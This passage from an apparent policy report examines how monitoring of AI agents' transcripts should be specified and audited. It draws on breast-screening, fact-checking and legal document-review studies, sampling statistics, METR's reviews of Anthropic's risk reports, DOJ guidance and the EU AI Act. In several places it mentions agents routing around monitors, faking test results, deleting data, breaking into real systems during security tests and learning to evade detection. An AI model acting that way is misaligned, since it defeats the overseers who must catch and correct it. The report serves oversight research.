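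According to Pistillo and colleagues, existing monitors can block actions, but generally only individual ones, and agents keep looking for a way around them. Checking actions afterwards can be slow. If one incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers reading a total of 50 transcripts a week would need almost two years to clear them. In everyday coding, the developer using the agent often catches mistakes as they happen. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, concludes that this safeguard is unlikely to scale to agents working in the background.

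A capable monitor may also work from written instructions, with no training by its user. Some of the largest effects in the legal experiments came from the training protocol, which such a monitor would not have. The research on prompts, cut-offs, final decisions and validation applies more directly.

### One model in seventeen workflows

There is little direct evidence from AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading developer using researchers' proposed protocols for AI-assisted oversight in production. It also reported no known literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Medical researchers have better data because they have tried the same model in different roles alongside human readers.

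Breast screening resembles document review in several ways. Roughly 1% of women screened turn out to have cancer, readers disagree, and a missed cancer may not be discovered for years. In the UK, two people usually read each mammogram, and a further review, called arbitration, settles disagreements. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested one commercial model on mammograms from 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. They specified 17 workflows in advance.

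The usual readers did not see the model's output. If the model flagged a woman for more tests and the usual readers had not called her back, other readers looked again. These other readers checked 1,345 women and called back 55, of whom 11 had cancer. Routine screening had already found cancer in 106 other women. The researchers simulated most of the other workflows from the recorded decisions. The table compares five of the 17 workflows with routine screening.

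| Role of the model | Cancers found | Women called back | Reading work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check, sensitive cut-off | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Extra check, stricter cut-off | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
| Replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | −0.9% | −5.8% | −44% |
| Replaces the second reader only when both would not call the woman back | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| As in the row above, plus the sensitive extra check | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

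The same model could therefore find more cancers but add work, save work without finding more cancers, or find more cancers while saving work. The rows also differ in which of the vendor's preset cut-offs they use, but choosing a cut-off is a workflow decision. The savings in the last row assume that one person does each extra check, and fall to 19% if three people do.

The study found only 11 extra cancers. Some of its authors worked for companies that developed the model, though a secure workspace kept the analysis separate from the vendor. The simulations also assume that readers would behave the same way if they knew an AI was replacing their colleague.

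Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested how people respond to an AI's opinion. They took past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres, replaced the second reader's decision with a Google model's, and had 22 readers arbitrate. More than three years of follow-up showed which women were later diagnosed with cancer. In the table, the figures before arbitration count a woman as called back if either reader, human or AI, would have called her back.

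| Measure | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before arbitration | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers found | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Share found of cancers diagnosed between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Share of women without cancer not called back | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The AI's lead in cancers found shrank from almost ten percentage points to about one. These percentages imply that arbitration in the AI workflow spared about 3,900 women without cancer a callback but dropped about 117 women who had cancer or later developed it, roughly one for every 33 women spared.

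The arbiters weren't always careless. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women with cancer whose AI flags the arbiters had rejected. In 36 of those cases, the AI had not marked the right place. Similarly, a reviewer might reject a monitor's correct flag on a transcript if the monitor points to a harmless step.

Studies that stop measuring before the final human decision can make the tool look better. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that AI as a second reader raised cancer detection by about 18% to 20%, but that increase was measured before arbitration.

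Human decisions don't have to cancel the AI's gains. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software also helped them detect cancers. This workflow found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and was equally good at not calling back women without cancer. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. But the trial can't show whether the tool or the workflow produced the gain, because it tested both together against screening without AI and used a different model from the London study.

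Individual users of one product also vary widely. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used the same software to look for blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of its positive findings and others almost none. The overall rejection rate fell from 30% to 12% by the second year, but that alone can't show whether the radiologists learned when the software was right or became less careful.

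### People who check AI output with AI help

Some researchers have had people judge one AI system's output with help from another. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker also searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. To measure its confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times and calculated how often its verdicts agreed.

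| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| The fact-checker | 87.7% |
| The fact-checker, except for the 280 sentences it was least sure of, which people decide | 89.3% |
| The same, but people see the evidence the fact-checker found | 91.3% |

The whole gain came from those 280 sentences. The fact-checker got 60.5% of them right, people working alone 71.3%, and people with its evidence 84.5%.

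Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help, and only the search results with selected quotations significantly improved individual accuracy. When people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they did better if the verdict was right and worse if it was wrong, so average accuracy barely changed.

The results probably overstate the workflow's benefit somewhat, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the same sentences. Practice may also explain part of the last two-point gain, since people from earlier rounds could take part in the test with evidence. In a later round, more experienced raters without any help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. The best workflow had changed as the raters improved, because the evidence no longer helped them and seeing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

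A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on eight sets of tasks, such as spotting deception by AI models and unsafe plans by agents. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The people and Sonnet made different mistakes, so accuracy would have been 78% if someone could always have picked the better source for each question.

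The researchers tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and forms of help. Even when they chose the best rule for each after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. These tests used weaker measures of confidence than Jain and colleagues used in their 50 runs, which may partly explain the lower accuracy. A workflow that sends uncertain cases to people works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and that depends on the tool.

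AI help also made people worse at correcting the AI's errors. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% when they worked alone to 20.6% when they saw three possible answers from Sonnet. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when Gemini helped by breaking the questions into smaller tasks. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

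Accuracy on safe plans rose, but missing an unsafe plan usually matters more to an overseer than raising a false alarm. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models scored below 70%, so their results may overstate how much people could add on other tasks.

### The case for relying on the model

If the model is better than the people, giving people the final say can make the result worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Against that second baseline, the combination did 0.46 better when people were better than the AI and 0.54 worse when the AI was better.

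In one of the experiments, for example, participants used the same interface to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

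More recent AI has not reversed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

In medicine, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult the same version of GPT-4 either before or after forming their own opinion on difficult cases. Those who consulted it first scored 85% on average and those who consulted it afterwards scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%, so having the tool mattered more than when the doctors used it. GPT-4 alone scored highest, at 87% in the paper's results and 90% in its abstract, though not significantly higher than the doctors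 who used it.

A better model can also improve the results of an unchanged workflow. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions of a product on Norwegian mammograms. A newer version placed 93.5% of the cancers found at screening in its highest risk category, up from 87.1%. The Swedish trial had used the older version and sent mammograms in that category to two readers. With the new version, the same rule would probably send more cancers to a second reader. But the update made no real difference for cancers diagnosed between screenings.

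Monitoring AI agents may depend even more on the tool, because people already read so few transcripts. If the monitor in the invented example flagged only the 100 real cases a week, staff who read 50 flags a week would see half of them. Reorganising the staff could not achieve that with the original 100,000 flags. Models may also take over choices that people now make about how to use them. Arabzadeh and Clarke found that models often wrote better prompts than researchers did. A product could include automatic prompts, cut-offs and routing by default, so that their effect on quality came from the tool rather than the workflow.

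This argument is convincing for common errors on which a model has already proved more accurate than its reviewers. But much of the evidence comes from one kind of workflow. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, people saw the AI's output and made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, but the analysis doesn't show that the division caused them.

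Another option is to combine independent judgments. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which people and AI models together were more accurate than either alone, because they made different errors. A second model may be a poor substitute for the people, since Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between those of people and a model.

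Testing a model on its own also doesn't show how it will perform once people give it information. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines how models change their advice, for better or worse, after a doctor shares an initial diagnosis. Everett and colleagues saw signs of this in their trial, even though they had told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's opinion.

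None of these experiments tested a monitor on misconduct as rare as one case in a million, or on a system trying to avoid detection. Jain and colleagues argue that people should not fully trust AI raters that might learn to sabotage the rating process. Even if a developer removed people from routine decisions, it would still have to decide which actions to log, what counts as misconduct and what to do when the monitor flags something. It would also need evidence from a source other than the monitor that the monitor was good enough to make those routine decisions without people.

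## What a specification should fix and an auditor should check

Suppose a company has to check one million transcripts from its AI agents for serious misconduct, such as deleting a customer's data or faking a test result. Before starting, it writes a specification of how it will check them, so that an auditor can later compare the work with the specification.

### Two specifications for a million transcripts

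If a specification names only a monitoring model, two teams can both comply with it and get very different results. Suppose 200 transcripts contain serious misconduct. One team runs the monitor on every transcript, and it flags 160 of the 200. Staff read every flag and confirm 144 cases. The other team first discards transcripts of sessions that never touched a live system, which loses 80 cases. It also sets a higher alert threshold, so the monitor flags only 72 of the remaining 120, and hurried staff confirm 50. Although both teams use the same model, the first has a recall of 72% and the second 25%.

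A full specification fixes the choices that separated the two teams. Each item has a result from document review behind it:

| Item | Example | Legal result that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Population and filters | Every transcript from January to March, including tests, with no filter before the monitor | Three stages that each catch 70% of responsive documents find only 34% between them |
| Model version and prompt | The exact version, its settings and the full text of its instructions | The provider in the Irish experiment later changed its document queue, so one product name covers two protocols |
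| Reading order | Highest scores first | On Matter 201, the same classifier needed 6,000 documents under one protocol and 237,000 under another |
| Who judges, and with what authority | Two trained people judge each flag, and both must agree to dismiss it | Letting contract reviewers overrule the software cut recall by about 30 points in Redgrave's test |
| Stopping or alert threshold | Staff read every transcript that scores above 0.9 | In simulated reviews, the typical miss ranged from 18 to 50 points depending on the stopping rule |
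| Blind validation | An outsider judges a random mix of confirmed, dismissed and unflagged transcripts | Elusion tests gave higher recall than a blind sample on five of six Irish requests, by 16 to 36 points |
| Logging | Every score, prompt and judgment, with the name of whoever made it | The Conservation Law Foundation could not disclose experimental prompts that nobody had stored |
| What triggers a new test | A new monitor, prompt, agent model or type of task | A sample that a team has used to improve a search can't certify the improved version |

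The first item is easy to get wrong, even with a capable model and a motivated team. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic looked for cases where Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have been online, and disclosed three incidents in July 2026.

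The scan had missed a set of transcripts because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search to find the relevant ones in its hurry to disclose. Staff noticed the gap in August while preparing transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. A better monitor would not have caught that incident, because no monitor had received those transcripts.

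Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring but a weak measure of the search's recall. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and incidents that people have already found may be easier to find than the rest.

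### Three kinds of audit

An auditor can certify the tool, inspect the process or independently re-read a sample of the outcomes.

To certify a monitor, the auditor runs it on transcripts with known answers and reports how many failures it catches and how many false alarms it raises. The test is easy to repeat, and buyers can use it to compare products, but it doesn't measure whether or how a company uses the monitor. For example, Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A certificate for the classifiers could still have been accurate during those months.

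To inspect the process, an inspector compares the company's logs, prompts and staffing with its specification. An inspector could have caught that gap by asking which conversations the classifiers covered. Inspectors can also find mistakes in how a company interprets its evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers AI automating research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that the sample was too small and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

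A team can follow a poor specification perfectly and still miss most failures. An auditor may also see only what the company wrote down and chose to share.

To re-read outcomes, the auditor draws a random sample of all transcripts, including those the monitor never flagged, and has them judged by someone who doesn't know how the company classified them. Of the three audits, only this one directly estimates how much the whole process missed, and it works with any tool or workflow. But it can't detect an action that left no trace in a transcript, and it provides little information about failures too rare to appear in the sample. If the result is bad, it also may not show which stage failed.

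### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor reads *n* randomly chosen transcripts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so with 95% confidence the failure rate p is no higher than about 3/n, where n is the number of clean readings. A thousand clean readings rule out a rate above about 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean readings.

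Reading 30,000 transcripts at two minutes each, roughly the pace of Redgrave's contract reviewers, would take 1,000 hours, and an agent's transcript can be much longer than an email. Even then, the million transcripts could contain up to 100 failures. If only one of the million contained a failure, the auditor would have to read 950,000 of them to be 95% sure of catching it.

A good system can fail this test too. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the limit, a random sample of 30,000 will contain at least one failure about 26% of the time. One failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 in 10,000. A plan that tolerates one failure needs about 47,000 readings, and the auditor has to choose it before seeing the results, because extending the sample only after a failure turns up brings back the problem of peeking.

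### Reading the suspicious cases first

An auditor can find many more failures by sampling heavily from the transcripts that the monitor scores highest. Suppose the million transcripts contain 100 failures, 80 of them among the 10,000 that score highest. A random sample of 10,000 from the whole collection would contain about one failure. If the auditor instead takes 5,000 from the high-scoring group and 5,000 from the rest, the sample should contain about 40.

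The auditor then has to weight the results. Each failure from the high-scoring group counts as two, because the auditor read half of that group, and each failure from the rest counts as 198. The estimate for the high-scoring group would be about 80 failures, give or take 17.

However, the estimate for the rest would be poor. If the 5,000 transcripts read from the rest are all clean, up to about 600 failures could remain there, twice as many as if all 10,000 readings had come from that group. Sampling by score therefore helps the auditor find and study failures, but it can't by itself give a tight upper bound on how many the monitor missed.

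A tighter limit requires an assumption about the monitor. Suppose the auditor reads all 10,000 high-scoring transcripts and finds no failures. If the monitor has a chance *r* of ranking any given failure in that group, and failures are independent, the chance that *k* failures all escaped is (1 − r)ᵏ. The table shows the largest number of failures in the whole million that this clean result leaves plausible, again at 95% confidence:

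| Chance that the monitor ranks a failure in the top 10,000 | Failures that could remain |
|---|---|
| 1%, no better than random | 298 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 1 |

With the same amount of reading, an auditor can conclude that there are at most 298 failures or at most one, depending on how good the monitor is. This is a strong argument that the tool matters, but the auditor needs separate evidence for the value of *r*. Planted failures can supply some of it. But if an agent has learned to avoid whatever the monitor detects, its failures could have less than a 1% chance of a high score, and the auditor would do better to read at random, so it is sensible to keep part of the budget for random readings.

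### When the reader makes mistakes

The 3/n bound assumes that the reader recognises every failure. If the reader catches only a share *s* of them, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). Shi and colleagues' participants spotted 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans alone and 81.2% with Claude Sonnet's help. At those rates, 30,000 clean readings would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 9,000 and about 1 in 8,100, respectively. A reader who caught half the failures would need 60,000 clean readings to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000.

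That correction treats mistakes as random. If the reader never recognises a certain kind of failure, *s* is zero for that kind, and no number of clean readings puts an upper bound on how common it is. A second reader with the same training may have the same gap. An AI reader from the same family as the monitor could share the monitor's gaps, since Shi and colleagues found that even models from two different companies often made the same errors.

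False alarms can also outnumber the few real failures. A reader who wrongly reports one transcript in a thousand will produce about 30 false reports in a sample of 30,000. Someone has to check the reports. If the checker can dismiss them but never sees the transcripts that the reader passed, checking can lower the share of failures caught but cannot raise it. The auditor can measure *s* by slipping known failures into the sample, ideally of kinds that the reader has not practised on.

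### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company did not intend. Anthropic rated that risk as low, up from very low in February. One of the eight claims in the report's argument is that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own use of the models.

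In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept all their conclusions.

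Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The internal report included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who relied only on the public report would probably have overrated the monitoring.

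METR inspected Anthropic's process through the company's own description of it. The reviewers did not re-read a sample of transcripts, so they could not estimate how many cases the monitoring missed. Their main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will weaken as models become more capable, even if the monitoring stays the same.

METR had agreed to this review before Anthropic offered it fuller access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In November METR reviewed another part of the August report, on the automation of AI research, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data for that review. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it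 plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The auditor's fuller access did not give the public more evidence. METR published the review alongside its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

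Heavy redaction is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the report.

METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February report shows that a correct conclusion can rest on poor evidence. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone. Other evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to agree that the risk was very low. An auditor should therefore report separately on whether the company's conclusion is probably true and whether the company's evidence supports it.

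Auditors also need to be independent. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers provide access and free use of their models. Developers that grant access voluntarily can presumably also withdraw it, which gives them some influence over even an unpaid auditor.

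### What American prosecutors will ask

On December 3, 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI. Attorney General Todd Blanche issued it as a nine-page memorandum. The memorandum uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a September executive order requires, and covers many ordinary business tools as well as the most advanced models.

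*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight. If the deal later leads to a federal investigation, prosecutors should ask whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did, what warnings they had, and what the system did. The memorandum suggests asking whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve the evidence once an investigation began.

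Its main example of a choice to question is zero data retention, where the AI provider doesn't store prompts and outputs. Prosecutors should consider whether the choice was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. Companies sometimes limit retention to comply with privacy laws, and Robinson notes that it isn't yet clear how prosecutors will treat those cases.

The memorandum creates no new legal duties and does not require any particular technology, testing method or way of keeping records (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). But when deciding whether to bring charges, prosecutors will consider how well a company's leaders understood and controlled the risks. They may give a company credit for a sound program even if it failed to prevent misconduct, and detecting a problem early enough to fix and report it counts strongly in the company's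 favor. Telling an AI system to "follow the law" and restricting its technical permissions are not enough to show that a program works.

A company whose specification gave only the name of its monitor would struggle to answer these questions. The logging in the full specification would help a great deal. But reconstruction starts from a known incident, and explaining one incident doesn't show how many others went unnoticed. Good records help an auditor estimate that number mainly by providing transcripts to sample at random.

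### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

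Article 26 adds that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A developer's internal coding agents would probably not count as high-risk in either category.

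The two articles cover several items in the full specification, especially who judges and with what authority, but they don't require an organisation to measure how many of the system's errors its overseers catch. An organisation could appoint trained people with the authority to overrule the AI, like the arbiters in the London mammogram study, and give them a stop button. That would satisfy much of Article 14, even if the organisation never found out how often those people were wrong.

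### The case against detailed specifications

A specification that fixes the model version and the prompt could be out of date before an auditor finishes checking it. OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol all appear in METR's list of model evaluations within eleven months of each other. If the specification is slow to change, a company may keep using a worse monitor because the better one isn't in the document.

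They also invite box-ticking. Staff can record that two people judged every flag without recording that the second person always agreed with the first. Checklists end up covering whatever is easiest to verify, and it is easier to verify that a validation sample exists than that someone read it carefully.

A specification can also protect a bad result. In *Schulte*, the parties' order did not entitle the plaintiffs to LinkedIn's error rates. A company can likewise answer complaints about missed failures by pointing out that it followed an approved procedure. The Justice Department is willing to credit a program that failed, which carries some of this risk but is also fair, since even an excellent monitor will miss something.

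A specification could set the required outcome and let the company choose the method. For example, it could require the company to find at least 80% of serious cases, as measured by a blind sample, using any monitor, prompt or reading order. The Broiler Chicken order similarly applied the same kind of validation to reviews with and without software. Under such a requirement, a company could adopt a better model the day it came out, but it could not excuse a poor result by showing that it had followed a procedure.

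Random sampling works well for common failures but badly for rare ones. Wink reports errors in about 29% of coding sessions, and a random sample of 1,000 sessions can measure that rate to within three percentage points. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, finding the 50 known cases needed for Lewis and colleagues' test of 80% recall would mean reading about 500,000 randomly chosen transcripts, half of the million.

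Some outcomes are also hard to define. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Cotra adds that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Requiring a minimum score would increase the pressure to train for it.

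Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators publish far more of the evidence itself, so that other scientists can judge both the evidence and the investigators. Even a willing investigator may fall short of this. Cotra acknowledges that METR published an account of its methods but not its prompts when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

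A specification that leaves methods free still has to specify the measurement, including the population, the definition of a serious case, who judges the sample and whether the judges are blind. If it does, and failures are common enough to count, a company can safely choose its own model, prompt and reading order, provided that it logs them. Where failures are too rare to count, an auditor has to rely more on planted cases and on inspecting the process, so the specification has to fix more of the method.

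## Who gets the credit for a good or bad result

When a company's oversight works well, the seller of the monitoring model will want the credit. Vendors of document-review software have claimed this kind of credit for years, but a result reported as "the tool achieved 90% recall" usually depends on people as well as the tool. The tool ranked the documents, people trained it and chose where to stop, and someone else judged which documents counted as responsive.

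In a 2012 post on OrcaTec's blog, Roitblat attributes variation in results to the training documents, the algorithm and the judgments used for scoring. TREC scored every team in an exercise against the same judgments, so readers can compare the teams' results. But each team trained its software as it liked, so a gap between two teams could come from the training or the algorithm. Inconsistent scoring judgments also lower everyone's scores, so 60% recall at TREC doesn't mean the software would find 60% of the relevant documents in a lawsuit.

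### What TREC lets participants advertise

TREC makes participants sign an agreement about how they use the results. They may not place advertisements based on the results or send press releases about them to national media. Marketing literature may mention the results only if it makes accurate claims, names the measure used and cites the full proceedings. Participants may not compare themselves with other named teams on individual tests, and any comparison between systems needs a test of statistical significance.

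TREC explains that a valid product test would need more control over the task and the software than its research allows. A company may enter a prototype it doesn't sell, or weaken one part of its system to study another.

Effort varies too. According to NIST's proceedings, participants in the 2011 exercise could ask a senior lawyer to judge up to 1,000 documents per request and could add their own manual review. ArnoldIT's *The TREC 2011 Results and Predictive Whatevers* (2012) reports that six teams spent ten hours or less on document review in individual rounds. Recommind, whose software the defendant MSL used in *Da Silva Moore*, spent 150 hours in one round and 500 in another.

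Recommind then announced that it had "dominated TREC 2011". In its marketing, it claimed the highest F1 on all three requests and said that users of the next-best system would have to read about ten times as many documents to find the same number of responsive ones. It concluded from this that its customers would pay 90% less for document review. Recommind was crediting its software with whatever those hundreds of hours of work contributed.

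The ranking of teams also depended on the measure. eDiscovery Daily's *TREC Study Finds that Technology Assisted Review is More Cost Effective* compares recall with the number of documents reviewed, and by that measure OpenText, the University of Waterloo and Recommind each led on a different request.

TREC's official report called it "inappropriate – and forbidden" to claim that the results showed one system to be generally better than another (quoted in e-Discovery Team, *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track*, 2012). The organisers barred one participant for advertising invalid comparisons, and eDiscovery Daily identifies it as Recommind. The company confirmed that TREC had asked it to leave, but said this was for sharing results too early (news story quoted in Durusau, *TREC Document Review Project on Hiatus, Recommind Asked to Withdraw*, 2012).

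TREC can expose poor performance only among its participants. Dimm, who writes about e-discovery, describes a vendor that had not entered in 2009 but claimed its software compared well with that year's results on the fantasy football request. Cormack and Grossman complain that many vendors cited their 2011 article in support of products that used neither of the methods it had found successful. They also worry that lawyers will make the opposite mistake by trying one poor method and giving up on all technology-assisted review.

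### How 35% recall became 65% missed

Recommind's results reached the court in March 2012. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* wanted a larger validation sample, and their expert, Paul Neale, supported the request with figures from an unreleased draft TREC report. In *Declaration of Paul J. Neale in Support of Plaintiffs' Reply* (2012), he calculated that Recommind's recall had averaged about 35% and told the court that MSL would therefore fail to produce 65 of every 100 relevant documents. In *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Rule 72(a) Objection* (2012), the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that MSL's method risked missing "a staggering 65%" of them.

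Roitblat, whose company competed with Recommind, called this a misreading. He wrote that the 35% was the recall at the cut-off that maximised F1, but that lawyers care more about recall than precision and can read further down the ranking. From the graphs in the draft, he estimated that Recommind had reached 70% recall or more on the three requests, if one accepted a reasonable number of non-responsive documents.

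In Neale's figures for one run, the choice of cut-off changed Recommind's F1 by almost 38 points, although the ranking was the same. F1 would have been 62.3% at the best possible cut-off but was actually 24.7%, with 25.8% recall. An F1 of 62.3% requires recall of at least 45%, even with perfect precision, so the 25.8% must come from a worse cut-off than the one Roitblat described, probably the one the team picked using its own estimates.

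TREC published the information needed to separate the two. Its *Legal Track results* lists the hours people spent on a run by OpenText, the run's actual F1 and its F1 at the best cut-off. On one request, OpenText's estimates put the cut-off at 1,770 documents, which gave an F1 of 20.0%. The best cut-off, 4,274 documents, would have given 24.8%.

Neale was right that Recommind had advertised hypothetical scores. When MSL cited the success of Waterloo and H5 at TREC in 2009, he also made a good point: those teams used different methods, so MSL was like Toyota relying on safety tests of BMWs and Audis. But this argument also weakens the 65% figure, because Recommind's staff produced it by searching Enron's emails, whereas MSL's lawyers would train the software on MSL's files and choose their own cut-off.

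Recommind was no more consistent. It praised the TREC results in its marketing, but one of its employees told the court that relying on TREC was "wholly misplaced" because it was an academic exercise.

The court had to decide whether one particular review would be adequate, but both sides were arguing about a product's score. The plaintiffs' lawyers made this point themselves, writing that the real question was whether MSL's specific protocol would meet its obligations. In the ruling they were challenging, Peck (2012) repeated his earlier warning that lawyers hoping a judge would name one vendor's product as the court's preferred software faced "a long wait".

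### Results without names

The organisers of the Oracle study prevented this kind of advertising by keeping entries anonymous. Backstop, one of the participating companies, wrote in a post titled *Comment on early EDI* (2013) that participants could not publicly identify their own entries. The organisers could tell a vendor only which results were its own. Backstop wrote that it was very pleased with its results but could not say which they were.

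Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to enter, since a bad result can't embarrass them. It also keeps customers from learning which products are weak. The organisers could have kept the names secret and still published how each entry worked, for example "continuous active learning, two senior lawyers, 300 hours". Readers could then have looked for methods that did well, though a very unusual method might have revealed which company used it.

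### Dividing the credit between two parts

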